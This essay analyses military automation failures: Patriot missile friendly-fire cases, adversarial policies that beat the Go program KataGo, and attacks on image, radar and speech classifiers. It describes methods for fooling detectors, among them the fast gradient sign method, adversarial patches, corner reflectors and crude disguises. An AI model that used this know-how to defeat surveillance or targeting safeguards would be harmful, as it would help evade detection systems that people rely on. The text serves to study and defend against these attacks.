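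US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned this account in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). He inferred that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so nobody could be certain that the crew had properly checked the Tornado's identity. He also asked how the software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at Mach 2. The board established that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and its finding about the broad criteria partly answers his question about the software.

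Several people already knew about the main weaknesses. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had not corrected the problem or covered it in crew training. The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault in their IFF equipment, but engineers could have looked for power failures that gave no warning. The RAF then ordered changes to the cockpit warning and an IFF check after every take-off.

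### The F-16 that fired back

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. This time the pilot made the classification error, mistaking the radar for that of an Iraqi missile battery and firing at it. Nobody was hurt. A television reporter travelling with the Patriot battery said the soldiers thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary covers this incident in one sentence, without describing the identification or communications equipment involved. Better IFF might have stopped the radar crew from treating the F-16 as a target, but it would not have shown the pilot whose radar it was. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Their commanders could therefore have anticipated that a pilot might shoot back.

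### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April the computers showed a ballistic missile heading for a battery near Karbala, in central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

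According to Hawley, the director wanted the batteries only to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The apparent ballistic missile was a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. As the Patriot missile approached the supposed target, its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

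Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that operators at two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes it hard to tell which account is right.

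Central Command also found that the matching reports had made everyone more confident. That confidence was misplaced because the reports were not independent. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Poor communications had isolated the crew that shot down the Tornado, but in this case the links between units helped spread a mistake. The lack of an IFF reply would not have seemed suspicious, since ballistic missiles do not carry transponders.

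Some soldiers already knew about false tracks by then. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs had also seen them in Kuwait, where an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot.

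The launch procedure, however, was at most ten days old, so no test before the war could have covered it. This failure comes closest to one that did not exist at the time of testing, but a short rehearsal would have exposed it by showing that returning a launcher to ready meant firing it. The procedure is also an example of the bad fixes Littlewood and Strigini warned about, since commanders had introduced it to prevent another accident.

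The Air Force then took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents but left the batteries largely unable to stop ballistic missiles, which often land before a crew can get permission to fire. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire remains a problem for air defence generally. Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

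### Why crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts.

Hawley thinks the job itself encourages this trust. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. After a long period without trouble, they stop checking it and lose practice at running it themselves. When something odd happens, they first have to work out what is going on, and a Patriot crew may have only a minute. Training made this worse by concentrating on routine drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with somebody at the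 controls.

He wants to keep automation because a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the computer and when to check it. Too little trust can also be dangerous. The day after White's death, according to Riggs, the screens of the battery near Karbala showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. They were apparently right, but the same distrust might have led them to ignore a real missile.

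Hawley says that specialists like him are very good at predicting the kinds of error that automation will cause, but very weak at predicting when the errors will occur or how many there will be, which makes them known unknowns. He recalls an Army investigator telling him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. Such an early warning would be strong evidence that the failures were foreseeable, but this is Hawley's own recollection, and the paper was not published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check what the 1992 draft predicted.

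### Procurement, complexity or training

Ding thinks the main cause is the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials set the requirements first, contractors design and build the system, and soldiers try it only near the end. Designers may therefore produce confusing controls or fail to learn how soldiers will use the system. When soldiers find a problem, it may be too late and too expensive to change the design.

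Patriot's history contains evidence of this. Hawley told Ding that one early set of controls was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army, having already spent the money, issued it anyway. The General Accounting Office found that in earlier rounds of development the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. The laboratory's review after 2003 first examined the crews' alertness but ended up stressing design decisions made years before.

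For contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, a US Air Force team that develops software with continual feedback from users. When its flight-planning tool had problems during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one operation and a mistake in a flight plan is easier to reverse than a missile launch.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the F/A-18 case best, as Ding accepts, because the interaction between nearby radars was complex and hard to predict. But complexity does not explain why nobody passed on the warning from Jordan, and it explains even less about Dhahran, where the Army had already understood and corrected the error.

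Ding also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much in 2003, given how little time and information they had, but he probably underestimates them. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Riggs reports that another battery, about 100 miles south of the one that shot down White, was ordered to fire on the second F/A-18 in his flight, but its officers checked the data first and held fire. Those officers were further from the front and had more time, so the crew near Karbala might not have been able to do the same, but the example shows that training crews to check can save lives when there is time.

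Dhahran does not fit well with Ding's explanation, which blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. Information from Israeli users reached the project office, which corrected the software in about five days, and the Army changed Patriot's software six times during the war. The office then failed to tell its own crews how long they could safely run the system. Ding argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the disaster, but a one-line instruction to restart every few hours probably would have.

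Ding's argument explains why known faults, such as those in Mode 4 and the classification rules, stayed in place for so long better than it shows how much the waterfall model increased the risk of an accident. Ding compares three accidents with one success, but the armed forces developed most of their software under that model, including the software that helped Patriot stop Iraqi missiles in 2003. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare accident rates across many systems built with and without early feedback from users.

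## A superhuman Go program with a hidden weakness

The Patriot failures happened without a clever opponent. The board game Go shows how such an opponent can expose a weakness, and because computers can play thousands of games, researchers can measure the effect precisely. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that plays like a novice but beat KataGo in 97% of games.

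In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging, long before the game ends, which groups will survive.

### How KataGo learned to play

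KataGo's neural network takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. With the network alone, KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. It gets much stronger by searching through a tree of possible continuations before each move. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. On its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move with the highest score:

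average value + α × probability × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n is the number that follow the move being scored, and α is a constant. The average value favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which have hardly been searched. After a fixed number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

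KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves its search selected and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then played the next batch. The version the researchers attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

Both sides in those games always had the same habits, which left gaps in the training. If neither side builds a certain shape, the network gets almost no practice in judging it, and millions more games between the same two players may not help. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions.

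Wu already knew that self-play missed some positions, so he started some training games from hand-picked positions that rarely arise otherwise, including a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a different program by self-play without these positions. Ryan Li, a professional Go player, played the Flying Dagger against it and won.

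### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a way of playing designed to make a particular opponent play badly. To find one, Wang and colleagues trained a new program against a frozen copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The new program started as a small network with random settings and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

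The attacking program also searched ahead, and at KataGo's turns in the search it used KataGo's frozen network to predict the move. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. This is called grey-box access because it lies between white-box and black-box access. The attacker started out playing randomly and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search, each time the attacker won often enough.

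The first successful attack worked because KataGo passed too early, and a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo still had enemy stones inside areas it was about to win, and the computer scoring rules did not count those areas. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, although the loss looks like a technicality because human players would normally agree to remove such stones.

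The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But in some positions passing is the only safe move, so the fix forced KataGo to make a losing move instead. The researchers trained another attacker, which learned to set up such positions. A different training run against the repaired program led to a more serious attack, which also works on the unrepaired KataGo.

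### The cyclic attack

The cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker played so badly at first that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker placed a small group of stones that looked lost. KataGo gradually surrounded this group with a ring of its own stones. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found.

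A human would capture the small group inside the ring to give the ring room to survive. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have difficulty judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal play.

More search helped, but not enough:

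| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a way out. It chose a losing move in all five. Search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that threaten it. The attacker also set deeper traps when KataGo searched more. In a sample of the attacker's wins, KataGo's last chance to escape came about six moves before the capture when it used little search, and about eight moves before when it used ten million visits.

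Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, by Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 10% by a later estimate from Tseng and colleagues. The attacker was a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about novice level after more than 2,300 games. KataGo's average strength therefore did not indicate how badly it could lose to an opponent trained to exploit it.

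### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games, worked out its strategy and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo run by somebody outside the team. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players later used the same strategy against more programs, including FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent.

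As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in about three years of heavy use by enthusiasts and professionals. Somebody could have found it by looking, because it was already present and researchers had published a similar method of attack in 2020. Everyone knew that KataGo was not perfect, so weaknesses in general were a known unknown, but the ring was an unknown unknown until a program trained to beat KataGo found it.

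### Three defences

Wu began to repair KataGo in mid-December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published an early version of their work. He spent several hours choosing positions with rings, and KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

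Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. Each stopped earlier attackers almost completely, but new attackers beat every defended program:

| Defended program | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's training cost, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
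| Same program, another attacker | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Same program, another attacker | Under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

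The attacker that won 91% of games led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, rather than using a ring. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's network receives information about this rule, so the mistake is hard to explain. Giving KataGo more search largely prevented the mistake.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the "gift" attack won none of 200 games. But the researchers retrained an older attacker, which built a larger ring and won most of its games against the May version. The retraining took only about 0.7% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attacker's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

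Training on a few chosen positions might be too weak a defence, so Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the repaired KataGo. The repairs took 282 days on a single V100, a chip used for training networks, while the attacks took 5,114 days. A defender who already has an example of an attack can therefore fix it with fairly little computation, but finding the next attack takes much more. The final program was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

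These rounds gave some protection. One new attacker was very successful at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096. Another attacker, which had trained through all nine rounds, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Both used rings that a human would consider almost the same as the old ones. The program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, whereas a person who could defend against one ring could almost certainly defend against the rest.

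The remaining defence tested Wu's suggestion that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might fail to follow a large ring all the way round. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program played at about the level of a top human but had the same weakness. In one position on a small board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning when Black was ahead. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

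The 467% in the table is high because the transformer had trained for only a short time and the figure includes all the computing used to train the original attacker, so it does not mean that the transformer was hard to attack. Adapting that attacker took about 73% as much computing as training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, although they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks. In their training runs, the programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger.

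### What later work adds

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. To save engineering work, they left out a larger and stronger type of network that KataGo had just begun releasing, so their results don't show whether later versions are safe. They mention a separate 2024 study in which a hybrid of the two network types handled rings better but still misjudged some.

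The researchers remain hopeful that training a Go program on enough different attacks could make it safe, if finding attacks took less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that might help, called MADRID, which searches for situations in which a program fails and doesn't need to train an attacker first. Attackers could also use easier searches, so the benefit to defenders depends on whether they search first.

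The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Extra training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary data, but a new attacker then found a different weak point.

### What carries over to war

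The attacking program had a great advantage because it could query KataGo at will, and it played about a million training games. An enemy without a copy of an air defence system would have to practise on a substitute. In Go, the attacking program lost most of its strength against unfamiliar opponents, but Pelrine did not, because he understood the idea behind the attack. Secrecy may therefore protect a military system fairly well against a finely tuned trick, but much less against a weakness that a person can understand. However, the Go programs were all trained in similar ways, and a military system might differ more from anything the enemy can study. An army also usually cannot risk failing in the open, as Pelrine did when he needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later attacks.

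Go's fixed rules help both sides, but probably the defender more. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so Wu never had to prepare for an unknown kind of move. An enemy in war can bring a new decoy, jam a radio link or bomb a generator. The rules also help the attacker, because a trap that works in training works the same way in a real game, whereas a battlefield trick may not. Tseng and colleagues expect defence to be even harder outside Go. That seems likely where the enemy has many ways to interfere and can rehearse well, but their experiments do not show that it is true everywhere.

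KataGo's failure to adapt during play favoured the attacker. It could lose a hundred games to the same trick and lose to it again in the next. Soldiers using a system that kept failing this way would probably notice much sooner and switch it off or stop relying on it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while somebody is probing it, but such updates would also give the enemy a chance to poison the data. Adapting also doesn't help if the enemy saves the trick for one decisive attack.

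A human partner could have saved KataGo from these traps, since even an amateur can avoid them. Tseng and colleagues use this idea as a test of robustness. A program fails if an all-knowing observer could pick moments at which an ordinary player would consistently do better. A real operator would have to decide without that observer's help when to overrule a program that was reporting a 99% chance of winning, much as the Patriot crews had to decide when to doubt their computer.

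## Image recognition faced with new viewpoints and disguise

KataGo stayed confident in games it was losing, but only against an opponent trained to exploit it. When an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles in images was shown the target from a different viewpoint, it also stayed confident while wrong, even though no opponent was trying to fool it.

### A detector that was confident and wrong

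The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an Air Force test of a targeting program. The program did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, told the news site that the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

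These figures are rough, and Simpson did not say how many images they were based on. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times, which dates the test to 2021, describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment.

Simpson blamed the training data. That explains the low accuracy but not the high confidence. He did not describe the program's design, but most image classifiers calculate confidence in a way that allows this to happen. They give each possible label a score and then convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

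confidence in a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

With only two labels, "missile" and "no missile", the classifier's confidence depends on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 2.2 gives a confidence of 90%, because e^2.2 is about 9 and 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The formula doesn't measure how far a picture differs from the training images. A pipe or a lorry's trailer seen from above might raise the "missile" score as much as a real missile did in the side view, and the confidence would again be 90%.

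A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If the two don't match, developers can rescale the confidence scores until they do. But developers do this with images from the test conditions, P, and the match may disappear under the conditions of use, Q. Confidence often falls somewhat on unfamiliar images, but it is not guaranteed to fall as far as accuracy does.

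Anyone who knew that the program had learned from one angle could have expected it to have trouble with another. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, had warned in a 2020 report that "brittle" algorithms fail outside a narrow set of assumptions. The Air Force was right to test the program with a second sensor, which let it measure the problem.

Gaps in training images may be harder to fill for an air force than for a driverless-car company. The company can send out more cars to collect pictures, but an air force cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. It may have plenty of images from satellites and drones but very few of any other type. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can add a missing angle once somebody has noticed it is missing.

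### Attacks in the laboratory

An opponent might try to cause such errors on purpose. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined how well this would work in war. They imagined American forces using AI to search camera images, radar data and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy asset. They studied only attempts to hide the asset and left out decoys.

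They began with a simple neural network that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, with 73% accuracy. To attack it, they used the fast gradient sign method:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attack shifts each pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. An attacker without a copy of the model trains a substitute, calculates the gradient from that, and hopes the altered pictures will also fool the real model.

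| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal numbers (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10%, so even the black-box attack made the model nearly useless. The attack on KataGo, by contrast, rarely worked on other Go programs. Zhang and colleagues suspect the black-box attack worked because the pictures were so uniform that any substitute model would closely resemble the original. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different sensors, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

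They still advise armed forces to keep their models and training data secret. In this experiment, complete secrecy preserved just ten percentage points of accuracy, and they acknowledge in a note that revealing the details gave the attacker only a minor advantage. They expect the benefit to vary by system.

Two possible defences were disappointing. The first was to train several models and keep spares in case an enemy stole one. But the developers had to divide the training data among the models, and with three models, accuracy under a black-box attack fell to between 10% and 12%. The second was to shuffle the pixels in a way the enemy could not copy. This weakened the attacks but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

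The attacker in these tests could change every pixel of an image inside the computer. An enemy with that much access to a military network could do more damage in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues turned to attacks possible in the physical world.

### Patches on a Jeep

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to make a model miss or mislabel an object. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, gave the example of a sticker that makes an algorithm mistake a tank for a school bus.

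The RAND team hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving through desert and dense foliage from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, which is the best case for an attacker.

Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed patches could make the models detect the Jeep as two separate objects at low altitude. Above roughly 100 feet, the printed patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

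Printing and distance may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers had tested the digital patches on the image collections used to train the models, not on the film of the Jeep. The film was difficult for some of the models even without a patch. One model, trained on satellite images of towns, often labelled the unpatched Jeep as a building, though all three models could locate it in most frames.

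Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. The geometry supports this if the camera stays the same, because a patch that just works at 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to look the same size from 25,000 feet. But a surveillance aircraft may have a much stronger lens, which would enlarge both the vehicle and the patch. The estimate is therefore most reliable for a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, the kind Zhang and colleagues want the Pentagon to invest in.

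### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's report also argues that even an excellent patch would fail against video. Suppose it hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. The detector then succeeds in one frame in 100 on average, and at 30 frames a second:

100 frames / 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds per detection

Zhang and colleagues think this is often enough for a good algorithm to track the vehicle. They say in a note that they assumed errors in different frames were uncorrelated. The rule of three depends on the same kind of assumption, which is doubtful here because two frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

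Suppose instead that the patch either works or fails for a whole stretch of video, until the angle or the light changes. It still hides the vehicle in 99% of frames overall, but its failures now come in clumps:

| Length of each stretch | Average wait for a detection | Chance of a detection within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 95% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 10% |
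| 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | 1% |

The right length depends on how fast the view changes. A drone circling a moving vehicle constantly sees it from new angles, and patches are sensitive to angle, so ten seconds is probably too long there. A drone that watches for hours would still probably find the vehicle, but a weapon with ten seconds to choose a target might not. Raising an alarm on one frame in 100 also requires a detector that mistakes empty ground for a vehicle in far fewer than one frame in 100.

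The patches RAND tried still fell far short of a 99% success rate from a useful height, but the 3.3-second figure is no reason to be less concerned about better patches.

### Radar reflectors and the repair

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed image, even at night and through vegetation. Paint does not disguise an object from this radar, but metal can. A corner reflector, made of metal plates that meet at right angles, sends radar pulses back the way they came. A reflector a foot wide can produce a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

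Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. It scored 57 on mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a model locates and correctly names the vehicles. Its score fell to 32 with a simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56.

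That repair works almost completely, but only against the attack the defenders had already seen. KataGo's developer also stopped the original ring attack almost completely, but the next attackers varied it. RAND did not test larger reflectors, which its researchers expect could hide a vehicle altogether. They still think reflectors are a poor choice for an enemy, because bright spots in a radar image attract attention and might prompt someone to send a camera.

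The report estimates that in war, developing a countermeasure might take days to weeks. Software updates could reach the systems within hours, while training people would take weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is much harder to predict, because a detector that misses a vehicle raises no alarm for anyone to investigate.

### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues regard sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors, as a strong defence. A patch that hides a launcher from a camera does not hide it from radar or from a receiver that picks up the crew's radio.

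The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the system combines their evidence. Suppose each of three sensors misses a target 10% of the time, independently of the others. If two of the three must agree, the system misses 2.8% of targets. An enemy who blinds one sensor raises that to 19%, because the other two must now both detect the target. If a report from any one sensor is enough, the same attack raises the miss rate only from 0.1% to 1%. But with a 10% false-alarm rate per sensor, that rule would raise a false alarm on 27% of empty scenes.

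Sensors can also fail together. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, say that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path.

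Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions even when its label changed, and investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision. RAND's researchers recommend that military systems likewise keep a running record of every object instead of deciding anew each time what it is. That would help against a patch that works only from some angles, but less against an enemy who moves a launcher into a tunnel and switches off its radio.

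### Marines in a cardboard box

Marines defeated a detection robot with much less effort. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA's Squad X programme had sponsored the robot, which was meant to warn a squad when people approached. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to teach it what a person looked like. On the seventh day, Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged them to touch the robot without being detected.

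All eight Marines fooled the robot. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for others to hear. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. They had little natural cover because the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

The story is good evidence that such disguises can work, but poor evidence of how often. It rests on one official's recollection, and retellings differ in small ways (WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) has the somersaults covering 300 yards). Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a robot that detects disguised people up to 31% of the time:

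(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.31

That calculation treats the eight attempts as independent, but the attempts within each of the two pairs were not. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since.

Root knew in general that posture mattered, and told Scharre that a person walking looks different from a person standing or carrying a weapon. Unusual postures were therefore a known unknown, but apparently nobody had thought of the box. The Marines exposed this gap in a one-day contest, using some cardboard and a tree. They had an advantage that an enemy would lack, because they had supplied the training data and knew it showed people walking.

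### Simple and sophisticated attacks

The box succeeded where the patches failed partly because it hides the human outline, which any detector of people is likely to rely on. It does this at any distance and without access to the model, whereas a patch adds a pattern that is tuned to a particular model and must be clearly visible to the camera. However, a human guard would notice a box moving across a roundabout.

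RAND found something similar with sound when its researchers tried to stop a model from identifying speakers of Mandarin, which it normally did with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack that added almost inaudible static reduced accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%, even though people could not hear a 10% cut in that rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed for a different task, corrupting transcripts. But the crude methods also needed no knowledge of the model.

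Zhang and colleagues at RAND judge that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. They are probably right about the patches they tested, especially as they gave the attacker full knowledge of the models. But they reason partly that an enemy usually has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. Even if patches are a minor threat, an armed force would still have to prepare for nets, smoke and cardboard.

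The Air Force detector's accuracy collapsed when the Air Force changed only the sensor and the view. An enemy could exploit such a weakness by parking missiles where aircraft have to look from an unfamiliar angle. It makes sense for testers with limited time to try new viewpoints and crude disguises first, because these take little effort to test and an opponent is likely to think of them.

Computed patterns still deserve some attention. RAND's short search used a few models and one main way of making patches, so a better-funded enemy might find more. Its researchers also warned in 2022 that attacks on speech recognition were getting close to practical use. One method that only needed to query a model had succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests with audio played through the air, though mostly in quiet rooms.

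### From GARD to SABER

DARPA set up its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because defences tended to work only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to protect models against broad categories of attack and to measure defences in realistic scenarios. Its researchers released a virtual testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of images for studying printed patches. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD's manager wanted the tools to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences.

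GARD's success is hard to judge. Turek told an audience in March 2024 that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical attacks, but he gave no success rates. He also said DARPA had passed some of the defenses to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The programme was due to wind down that year, and the Pentagon requested no further money for it.

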